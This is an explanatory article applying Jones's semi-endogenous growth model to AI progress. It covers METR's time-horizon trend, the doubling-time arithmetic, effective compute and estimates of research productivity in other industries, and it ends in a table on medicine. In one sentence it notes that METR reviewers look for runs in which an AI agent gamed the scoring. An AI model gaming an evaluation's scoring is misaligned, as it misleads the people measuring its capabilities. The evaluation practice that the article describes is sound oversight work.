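# Semi-endogenous growth theory and the pace of AI progress

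## AI doubling times and the growth of research effort

Semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones set out in 1995, explains long-run technological progress as the product of research. Its central claim is that steady exponential progress needs exponentially growing research effort, because each further gain takes more work than the last. The theory is "endogenous" because it explains progress through the research that people choose to do, whereas older theories took progress as given. It is only "semi-endogenous" because the long-run pace depends on how fast research effort can keep growing, which for a whole economy depends mostly on population growth.

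Jones had national economies in mind, but researchers now also apply the theory to artificial intelligence (AI). By at least one widely used measure, AI systems have improved exponentially for several years. Over the same years, the companies that build them multiplied their spending on computing power and hired many more researchers. They cannot keep increasing spending at that rate forever, and the theory offers a way to work out how the pace of AI progress changes when the growth in effort slows.

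### Growth rates, doubling times and elasticities

A growth rate is the proportional change in a quantity over a period. A laboratory that goes from 100 researchers to 120 in a year has grown by 20%. For fast growth over several years, economists prefer the logarithmic growth rate, the yearly change in the quantity's natural logarithm, because the yearly rates sum to the total. If the laboratory goes from 100 researchers to 200 in one year and to 400 in the next, its logarithmic growth is 0.693 each year and 1.386 in total, while its percentage growth is 100% each year but 300% in total. A quantity that grows at a constant rate follows a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, and the slope of the line is the growth rate.

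A quantity growing at a constant logarithmic rate g has a doubling time of 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A growth rate of 0.1 a year gives a doubling time of 6.9 years, and a rate of 1.3 a year gives about six and a half months. If the growth rate falls over time, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more computing power for experiments makes a laboratory's improvements arrive 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 as computing power grows, the laboratory needs four times the computing power to double its pace.

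### The time horizon

The trend most often cited as evidence of steady exponential progress in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI system's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled human would need to do them.

METR uses a suite of well-specified tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the length of each task. An AI agent, meaning a language model with tools and a program that lets it act step by step, then tries every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that gives the agent's probability of success for each task length.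 The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and METR also reports the length at which it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. The even chance of success at that length is an average, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for somebody new to the job, such as a freelance contractor, since the people METR hires know nothing of the project beforehand.

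METR reported in March 2025 that the 50% time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the figures in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The doubling time for 2019–2025 was 196 days under both suites, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of rerunning them. For models since 2023, where METR could compare the suites properly, the doubling time was 131 days under the new suite and 165 under the old one.

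On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. That 91-fold rise is about six and a half doublings in 32 months, or one roughly every five months. METR's figure of 131 days comes from a line fitted to all the leading models of the period and is a little shorter.

Part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. Under the new suite, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The confidence intervals for the two post-2023 doubling times (129 to 211 days for the old suite, 107 to 161 for the new) overlap. According to METR, the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

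By then the strongest models were almost too capable for the suite to measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update that included much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

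| Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | First suite, as published in March 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2019–2025 | January 2026 suite, with old estimates for the oldest models | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | First suite | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 suite | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 suite | 89 days | 17-fold |
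| Recent models | November 2026 suite | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, which are uncertain because most human completion times in the November suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons shift together and the slope of the trend line doesn't change. One bias could still matter, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test it. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow with task length and distort the slope.

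The trend also comes mainly from tasks on which a machine can check success, and companies can train models directly on similar problems. The November update added a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. However, Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on that task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Faisal also cites the writer Ramez Naam's calculations from internal company data, which put the 80% horizon on real workplace tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The doubling time of the time horizon therefore applies to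 checkable technical tasks, and progress on other work may run at a different speed.

### The inputs that grew alongside it

METR's chart plots the ability of AI models against calendar time, but the models improve because companies work on them, with resources that have also grown exponentially.

The resources that go into AI research include training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), experimental compute (the computing power that developers use to test ideas before a final training run), and research staff. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compiles data on OpenAI's training and experimental compute from 2018 to 2025, using the company's tax filings and estimates by the research group Epoch AI. On a logarithmic scale, this compute and the time horizon of OpenAI's models follow roughly straight lines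 with nearly the same slope. The company's staff was also growing quickly.

This record does not show what would have happened if the inputs had grown more slowly. The horizon may have doubled every seven months because compute and staff kept multiplying, in which case its growth would have slowed with theirs, or good ideas might have kept arriving at much the same rate in a laboratory of constant size. Both explanations fit the same pair of straight lines, because the inputs grew throughout the years on record.

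More training compute makes a model better even if the training method stays the same, while better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures the improvement in methods. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every nine months. They add that a fuller account would also cover what models can do after the first stage of training and allow for gains that depend on the scale of the model.

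Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that uses ten times the compute with methods three times as efficient has raised its effective compute thirtyfold. (Not everyone uses the term this way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to the computing power that runs finished models as automated researchers, adjusted for their efficiency.)

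Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. Logarithmic growth rates of two factors add when the factors multiply, so the assumption leads to a short formula:

growth rate of the time horizon = elasticity × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)

The elasticity is the percentage gain in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. With an invented elasticity of 0.8, and invented growth rates of 1.0 a year for training compute and 0.6 for algorithmic efficiency, the horizon grows at 1.28 a year and doubles every six and a half months, close to METR's long-run trend. If training compute stops growing while algorithmic efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate drops to 0.48 and its doubling time rises to 17 months. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because it comes from research,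 which uses staff and experimental compute. If growth in those inputs also slowed and algorithmic efficiency grew only half as fast, the doubling time would be nearly three years.

Growth theory is needed to estimate how much algorithmic progress would slow, because the formula does not cover this.

### What it means for inputs to stop accelerating

People usually ask what happens to AI progress if its inputs "stop accelerating", but that phrase is ambiguous. A budget that doubles every year accelerates in dollars, because it adds more dollars each year than the year before, while its logarithmic growth rate stays constant. Someone who says the budget has stopped accelerating could mean any of the paths below, which all start from one unit of research input.

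| Path of research input | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Growth in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth (doubles every year) | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Slower exponential growth (doubles every two years) | 1.4 | 5.7 | 32 | 41% |
| Growth by a fixed amount (one unit a year) | 2 | 6 | 11 | 10% |
| No growth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Economists have a theory for this because older industries had the same problem first. Cunningham and colleagues, citing work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, note that stable growth has taken ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Jones's idea production function relates the pace of progress to research effort and the current level of technology. Economists can use it with that evidence to predict what happens when the effort slows.

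Tadepalli gives reasons to expect the same in AI. Developers can find each idea only once, and they have already used some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

If ideas get harder to find, the paths in the table affect the technology's doubling time differently. Steady exponential growth in research input keeps the doubling time constant. Slower exponential growth leads, after a transition, to a longer but again constant doubling time. If research input grows by a fixed amount each year, or not at all, the technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last, without limit. These results assume that research input comes from outside, through hiring and chip purchases. Once AI systems do part of the research, better AI adds to research input, which can then grow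 even if headcount and computing power stay constant.

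## The Jones model of how research produces progress

Jones's model loosens one assumption in an earlier model by the economist Paul Romer. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) describes technology as a stock of designs that companies pay people to invent. Any number of people can use a design at once, unlike a machine or a worker, and economists call this property nonrivalry. A company that wants to double its output of hard disks needs a second factory and a second workforce, but it can use the same design in both factories.

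### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

In Romer's model, the number of new designs each year is proportional to the amount of research and also to the number of designs that already exist. With A for the level of technology, I for research input and θ for a constant, the rule is:

dA/dt = θ · I · A

The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, θ · I. Romer held the population and its total education fixed, so research input settles at a constant level and technology grows at a constant rate forever. For example, a fixed group of a thousand researchers could keep doubling the level of technology every ten years.

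Romer defended the rule by comparing an engineer working today with one who worked a century ago. Both have the same years of training, but today's engineer gets more done because she can use a century of solved design problems. This is a good reason to think that past discoveries help, but the rule requires the much stronger assumption that an engineer's output rises in exact proportion to the stock of designs. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of his model, and wrote that only evidence could settle whether research opportunities were running out. He chose exact proportionality partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that opportunities were diminishing.

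Under Romer's rule, the growth rate, θ · I, is proportional to the amount of research people do, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate, and a steadily growing research workforce makes growth accelerate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. Jones (2004) reports in *Growth and Ideas* that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. Over the same period, income per person in the United States stayed close to the trend of about 1.8% growth a year that it had followed since 1870. If the rule were right, an economy growing at 2% in 1950 should have been growing at about 16% by 1993.

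Jones kept the structure of the rule and put exponents on both inputs:

dA/dt = θ · I^λ · A^φ

Romer's model is the special case in which λ and φ both equal 1. Jones required φ to be below 1. Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, quotes Jones's 1995 description of φ = 1 as "a completely arbitrary degree of increasing returns". Horii also reports that Jones considered zero the most natural value for φ, but saw good reasons why it could be positive or negative.

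Several economists tried to preserve Romer's result by spreading research over more and more products. In their models φ is still 1 for each product, but the number of products grows with the population, so research per product stays constant and so does growth. Jones replied that this requires two exact coincidences instead of one, because φ must equal 1 and the number of products must grow in exact proportion to the population. The models also imply that progress on any single product should not get harder, but studies of individual technologies have mostly found that it does.

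The arguments against φ = 1 do not establish how far below 1 φ is. Jones conceded in 2004 that the evidence did not necessarily rule out a value of 0.95, and that an economy with that value could not behave very differently from Romer's. Forecasts therefore depend more on how far φ is below 1 than on whether it is below 1.

### What the exponents measure

The exponent φ measures how the existing stock of technology affects the output of a given research effort. Suppose a laboratory with a fixed staff adds 10 units a year to a technology whose level is 100, and the technology later reaches 400. If φ is 0.5, the same staff then adds 20 units a year, because the earlier discoveries gave them better tools and more to build on. Economists call this "standing on shoulders". If φ is 0, the staff still adds 10. If φ is −0.5, it adds only 5, because earlier researchers made the easy discoveries. Jones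 compares this case, usually called "fishing out", to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

Both effects probably operate in every field, and φ measures their net effect. φ can therefore be positive even with a lot of fishing out, as long as better tools more than make up for it.

The exponent λ measures what happens when more people do research at the same time. Two companies racing for the same patent may do the same experiments, and only one of them adds anything new. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the input. A low λ also makes haste expensive. A hundred researchers working for ten years and a thousand working for one year put in the same number of hours, but with λ at 0.5 the crash programme achieves just under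 a third of what the slow one does. (The measure of achievement in this comparison is the rise in A^β, which a later formula explains.)

The constant θ only sets the units. Its value changes if somebody counts researchers in thousands or measures technology on a different index.

### Two meanings of "harder"

People who say that ideas are getting harder to find may mean either of two things, and the model separates them. Dividing the idea production function by A turns it into a rule for the growth rate:

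g_A = θ · I^λ · A^−β, where β = 1 − φ

β is the difficulty parameter. If it is above 0, the growth rate falls as technology advances, unless research input rises to compensate. That only requires φ to be below 1. The claim that past discoveries make new ones harder is stronger, because it requires φ to be below 0. In between, each researcher adds more than her predecessors did and growth still slows, because her additions don't keep pace with the stock they add to.

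The table continues the example of a laboratory with a constant staff, which adds 10 units a year, or 10%, when A is 100.

| φ | β | Yearly gain when A reaches 400 | Growth rate when A reaches 400 | Do past discoveries help? | Does exponential growth get harder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 10% | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 2.5% | No effect | Yes |
| −1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.6% | They hinder | Yes |

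In practice, φ can be positive or negative. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gives rough values of 0.8 for the density of transistors on computer chips and −2 for the American economy as a whole.

The sign of φ also depends on the scale used to measure technology. Suppose a second observer of the row with φ at 0.5 records the fourth root of A instead of A. On the new scale β is four times as large, so it rises from 0.5 to 2 and φ falls to −1. The same history of research now looks like fishing out. The sign of β stays the same under any such change, so "exponential growth gets harder" is the more robust of the two claims. The size of β does change, so a value for one measure of AI progress doesn't apply to another without conversion. If the time horizon rises as some power of effective compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the two measures have different values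 of β even though the same research drives both.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, suggest a test for choosing whether to use an index of technology, its logarithm or its exponential as A. The model suits a measure if exponentially growing research input should eventually make that measure grow exponentially too.

### Balanced growth and the returns to research

Suppose research input grows at a constant rate g_I. The growth rate of technology is θ · I^λ · A^−β, so it stays constant only if the rise in I^λ exactly cancels the fall in A^−β. Logarithmic growth rates make the condition easy to write, because raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. I^λ grows at λ · g_I, and A^−β shrinks at β · g_A. Setting the two equal gives:

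λ · g_I = β · g_A

g_A = λ · g_I / β = r · g_I

This state is balanced growth, and r = λ/β is the returns to research. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, then r is 0.5, and technology doubles every two years when research input doubles every year.

If β is above 0, the growth rate of technology in an economy or industry moves towards r · g_I from any starting point. When technology grows faster than this, difficulty rises faster than research input can offset it, and growth slows. When technology grows more slowly, research input more than offsets the rise in difficulty, and growth speeds up. In Romer's case β is 0, so nothing offsets the growth in research input, and the growth rate rises for as long as the input does.

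The level of research input does not appear in the balanced growth formula. If a government doubles the research workforce once and lets it grow as before, the growth rate jumps by a factor of 2^λ and then drifts back to where it was. The level of technology ends up 2^r times as high as it would have been. Jones concluded that a research subsidy makes a country richer and speeds up growth during the transition, but that the usual kind of subsidy does not change the long-run growth rate.

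The formula also suggests a quick way to measure r, which is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research that went into it:

r = g_A / g_I

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It is exact in balanced growth but can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, if a laboratory has just stopped hiring, g_I is zero while its technology is still improving, so the ratio is infinite. They show that the method works reasonably well if research input has risen throughout and λ is large, but that it can be misleading when λ is small.

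Even a perfect measurement of r cannot determine λ and β separately. A field with both at 1 has the same r as a field with both at 0.5, and as long as their research inputs grow at the same steady rate, their records look identical. The records diverge when the input slows. Erdil and colleagues calculate that estimating all the parameters requires the level of technology on at least four dates, along with the research input between them. The input must also have departed from steady exponential growth at some point, since a perfectly steady record fits every pair of λ and β with the right ratio.

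### Why income per person follows population

Jones wanted to explain income, so his model has one more step, from technology to output. In his 2022 review, total output is A^σ multiplied by the number of workers who make goods, where σ measures how much technology adds to production. Dividing by the population shows that output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not ideas per head. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use copies of one spreadsheet program.

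Income per person therefore grows at σ · g_A, which in balanced growth is σ · r · g_I. The remaining question is how fast research input can grow in the long run. Researchers are a share of the population. The share can rise for decades, but it cannot pass 100%, so eventually the number of researchers grows no faster than the number of people. If n is the growth rate of the population:

growth of income per person = σ · λ · n / β

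Better education does not remove the limit. By the usual estimates, each extra year of schooling raises a worker's productivity by a roughly constant percentage, and people can spend only so many years in school. More schooling can therefore make the research workforce permanently more productive, but it cannot keep raising productivity indefinitely.

Critics have pointed out that Jones's model also requires something to grow in exact proportion to its own size, the kind of assumption he objected to in Romer's model. Jones accepts that any model of steady exponential growth needs such an assumption, and argues that it is least objectionable when applied to population. Twice as many people have roughly twice as many children, but there is no comparable reason to expect twice as many ideas to lead to twice as many new ones.

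The formula applies to the world, or to all the countries that share ideas, but not to single countries. Luxembourg, for example, grew rich on ideas developed elsewhere. The closest thing to a clean test is a comparison by the economist Michael Kremer, which Jones recounts, of five regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. When European ships reconnected them around 1500, the order of their technological sophistication matched the order of their populations when they were cut off. The model predicts this result, but five regions with different climates, crops and animals are thin evidence.

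Over shorter periods, population explains much less. Jones estimates that it accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in American income per person since 1950. Rising research intensity, meaning the share of people who do research, contributed 0.7 points and longer schooling 0.5. The rest came from a better allocation of talent and resources (0.3) and from more people in work (0.2). Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between population and research intensity depends on a value he assumed. Still, the main sources on his list cannot keep rising forever. An economy can grow well above its long-run rate for half a century because its research effort is growing faster than it can sustain. This is even more true of AI research, whose staff and computing power have grown many times faster than any population.

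### Four paths for research input

The model has an exact solution for any path of research input, which Erdil and colleagues derive in two lines. Multiplying the growth equation by A^β turns its left-hand side into the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. The right-hand side then contains only research input, and adding it up over time gives:

(A/A0)^β = 1 + β · g0 · S

A0 and g0 are the level and growth rate of technology at the start. S is the sum over time of (I/I0)^λ, where I0 is research input at the start, so a year of research at the starting level adds 1 to S. Each year of research increases A^β by an amount that depends only on that year's input. The difficulty lies in converting A^β back to A.

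In a toy example of the solution, a technology has been doubling every year and β and λ are both 1, so research input has also been doubling every year. At time zero, research input switches to one of the four paths that a budget might take after it "stops accelerating". The table sets both the technology and research input to 1 at time zero.

| Research input from time zero | A after 5 years | A after 10 years | Doubling time at the pace of year 10 |
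|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every year | 32 | 1,024 | 1 year |
| Doubles every two years | 10.3 | 63 | 2.0 years |
| Grows by one unit a year | 13.1 | 42.6 | 3.9 years |
| Stays constant | 4.5 | 7.9 | 7.9 years |

**Steady exponential growth.** The doubling time stays at 0.693/(r · g_I), which is one year here.

**Slower exponential growth.** Technology settles gradually into its new balanced growth. The gap between its doubling time at the current pace and the new long-run doubling time shrinks at a rate of λ · g_I, where g_I is now the new growth rate of input. When λ is 1, the gap halves each time research input doubles. In the toy case, where the new long-run doubling time is two years, the doubling time is 1.5 years after two years, 1.75 after four and 1.875 after six. After a sharper slowdown, input takes longer to double, so technology takes longer to adjust.

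For whole economies, this transition can take longer than a lifetime. Jones calculates that growth in technology takes 14 years to fall halfway from 2% a year to a long-run rate of 1% if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2. The transition is slower with the lower β because research input then needs to grow much more slowly to sustain the same long-run growth. These times shrink in proportion as growth gets faster. For a technology whose doubling time is lengthening from one year to two, growth falls halfway to its long-run rate in about five months if β is 3 and about six years if β is 0.2.

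If research input grows by a fixed amount each year, then after many years the growth rate of technology is close to (1 + λ)/(β · t), where t is the time since that pattern began, so it halves whenever t doubles. In the toy case, technology is further ahead after five years with one extra unit of input a year than with input that doubles every two years, and it falls behind only later. The size of the yearly increase has little effect on the long-run growth rate. With λ at 1, a laboratory of a thousand people that hires another thousand every year will eventually improve its technology only twice as fast, in percentage terms, as a laboratory that never hires again, although its technology will be at a far higher level.

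**No growth.** If research input stays constant, S is simply t, so A^β rises by the same amount every year. The growth rate of technology is then:

g_A = g0 / (1 + β · g0 · t)

The growth rate doesn't change on the day of the freeze, because it depends on how much research people are doing, not on whether that amount is rising. It then falls, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, reaching half its initial value after 1/(β · g0), which is 1.4 years in the toy case.

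Each time A doubles, A^β rises by a factor of 2^β. Since A^β rises at a constant speed and has 2^β times as far to go on each doubling as on the last, each doubling takes 2^β times as long. In the toy case β is 1, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. A rises by 0.693 a year, so going from 1 to 2 takes 1.4 years, from 2 to 4 takes 2.9 years, and from 4 to 8 takes 5.8 years. If A kept its initial growth rate, it would double ten times in a decade, but because each doubling takes longer, it doubles only about three times.

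The result is very sensitive to β, the difficulty parameter. The next table uses the same technology, which doubled every year before the freeze, and varies only β.

| β | Factor by which each doubling lengthens | First doubling (years) | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.4 | 27 | 215 |

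λ appears nowhere in this table, because it governs only what happens when the research input changes. This is where the two fields with the same r part ways. The field with λ and β both at 1 needs 5.8 years for its third doubling after a freeze, and the field with both at 0.5 needs 2.4. An estimate of r alone cannot tell a forecaster which of them AI research resembles.

When research input is frozen, the growth rate of technology approaches zero, but its level still grows without bound. Groth, Koch and Steger (2010) worked out this case in *When economic growth is less than exponential* because they thought economists had misdescribed it. They quote the economist Alwyn Young's remark that without sufficiently strong spillovers from past research, development "grinds to a halt". The absolute yearly gains in technology increase when β is between 0 and 1, stay constant when β is 1, and shrink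 without ever reaching zero when β is above 1. The two ends of this range are exponential growth at β = 0 and complete stagnation at β = ∞.

Holding research input constant still requires someone to keep paying for it. Romer noted that if an engineer's productivity in research stopped rising in proportion to the stock of designs, people would move from research into manufacturing, and growth would slow further. Groth and colleagues confirm this for an economy with a constant population. If a planner values the future even slightly less than the present, the best plan eventually moves everyone out of research, and technology stops improving. Growth lasts at constant input only if the planner gives future generations equal weight. A company that answers to investors is unlikely to be that patient, so a freeze in AI research budgets might well turn into a cut.

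The smooth curves also depend on the form of the equation, which Jones chose for convenience. He wrote that economists had little reason to believe that a fixed power law correctly describes how research produces ideas. Some discoveries set off a cascade of others, and some fields stall for decades. The travel time from New York to San Francisco, for example, has not improved in decades. A cascade during a freeze would bring the next doubling sooner than the 2^β rule implies, and a stall would delay it.

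## Estimates from national economies, industries and firms

When research input slows or stops growing, the pace of progress depends heavily on β, the difficulty parameter. Economists have estimated β for the American economy, for single technologies such as computer chips and corn, and for individual firms. Nearly all their estimates are above 0, as Jones's theory requires, and these positive estimates range from 0.2 to about 7.

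### The American economy

Economists often measure a whole economy's level of technology, A, by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that labour and equipment do not account for. Jones's original evidence was that the number of researchers multiplied while growth in TFP and in income per person did not speed up.

This comparison was enough to reject Romer's rule, but it gave no value for β. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, built a measure that does, and applied it to single industries as well as the whole economy. They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research input:

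research productivity = g_A / I

If λ is 1, this ratio equals θ · A^−β under the idea production function. Romer assumed that β is 0, which keeps research productivity constant. If β is above 0, research productivity falls at a yearly rate of β · g_A as technology advances.

They measure research input by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of men with a college degree. Without this step, rising wages would make research look less productive even in an economy that obeyed Romer's rule, because a laboratory whose budget and salaries both double can hire only as many people as before. The result, which they call the "effective" number of researchers, is the number of graduates that the whole budget could hire, including the part that pays for equipment and materials. It also partly adjusts for talent, because less able recruits earn less and so add less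 to the total.

An earlier draft by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), with the same title, gives the calculation for the United States. Its figures for research spending come from the national accounts and include what firms spend on creating software, music, books and films. Research effort, measured as the effective number of researchers, rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, or 4.3% a year. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year, because TFP growth slowed by a factor of just under 2 while research effort rose. The fall paused in the 1990s, when a productivity boom slightly outpaced the growth in research. On these figures, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

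One weakness of the input measure is the wage series. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able, so wages for someone of constant ability would have risen faster than average graduate earnings. The calculation would then exaggerate the growth in research effort. In the *Online Appendix*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) added one percentage point a year to wage growth to allow for this. Research productivity still fell by 4.1% a year, and by 4.4% when they used GDP per person instead of wages. Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that even a wage adjustment may not be enough, because the last researcher a firm hires may be less productive than the average one.

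The published article also gives a general reply to doubts about measurement, which Bui (2025) summarises in reading-group slides. Research input has doubled every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate of technology would have had to double at the same pace, which nobody has observed. Even if the official figures always understated growth by one percentage point, research productivity would still show a downward trend.

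This is a strong defence of the claim that research productivity fell, but not of the estimate of β. β is estimated by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the growth rate of technology, so an error in the growth rate makes β wrong too. If true TFP growth had been one percentage point a year higher than measured, the β of about 3.1 for the American economy would drop below 2.

### Computer chips

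The number of transistors on a processor chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues treat this as a constant growth rate of 35% a year. To measure research input, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. They used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned chips, since companies like IBM also worked on many other things. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because the number of transistors kept growing at the same rate, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

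The fall is 8-fold on their narrowest measure of research and 26-fold on their broadest. If they count only Intel's research, it is 347-fold, but this mostly reflects how small Intel was at the start, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. Erdil and colleagues point out that this problem is common in young fields. A narrow measure of research can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

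For chips, the choice of research measure hardly affects β, because the growth rate in the denominator is so large. The narrowest measure of the industry's research gives a β of 0.14 and the broadest gives 0.22. Using the industry's TFP instead of transistor counts gives about 0.3.

Some improvements in chips came from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science. Bloom and colleagues do not count that research as an input, so any contribution it made raises their measure of research productivity. This omission could explain the measured decline only if that contribution had shrunk over time, and they know of no evidence that it did.

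### Crops

Average American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year. Spending on research to improve seeds grew much faster. Between 1969 and 2009, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. Research productivity fell for all four crops, at rates ranging from 3.4% a year for cotton to 9.9% a year for corn.

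When Bloom and colleagues also counted research on crop protection, such as pesticides and herbicides, they found a smaller increase in research, between 1.7-fold and 7.3-fold. Research productivity still fell for three of the crops but rose by 1.3% a year for cotton. The broader count seems at least as reasonable, since crop protection also raises yields per acre.

Critics also have their best data in agriculture. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers in the same year. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that takes years to raise productivity and later loses its value, so this year's productivity depends on decades of earlier work. Alston and Pardey accept that research effort has grown much faster than agricultural productivity, but dispute that this means ideas are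 getting harder to find.

The delay between research and its effect on yields can't by itself explain the decline in research productivity. If research grows at a steady rate, the research of 20 years ago is a constant fraction of today's, so using the older figure changes the level of research productivity but not its rate of decline. Depreciation is a better objection. If pests adapt to each new variety, some research only keeps yields from falling, and the amount of this maintenance may grow with the yields that farmers must protect. A constant research budget would then still produce less and less growth, but for a different reason than in Jones's model.

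There is some independent support for a slowdown. An essay in an OECD book notes that broader measures of technological progress in American agriculture have slowed too, and that climate change and pests don't easily explain the slowdown.

### Medicine

Measuring medical progress requires a different measure of output, because life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade rather than a constant percentage. Bloom and colleagues first counted new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The number approved each year shows little trend, while the industry's research effort grew by 6% a year from 1970. Research productivity in 2014 was about a fifth of its 1970 level, although it had been lower still in 2007.

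A count of new drugs gives minor and major drugs equal weight, so they also looked at deaths from cancer and heart disease. They estimated the years of life saved by progress against a disease by multiplying the share of deaths it causes, the years a typical victim loses, and the percentage fall in its death rate. Spending by disease was hard to find, so they measured research input by counting scientific publications about the disease, or only those that reported clinical trials.

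| Disease and period | Fall in research productivity, all publications | Fall, clinical trials only |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 1.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 8.2-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.3-fold | 25.3-fold |

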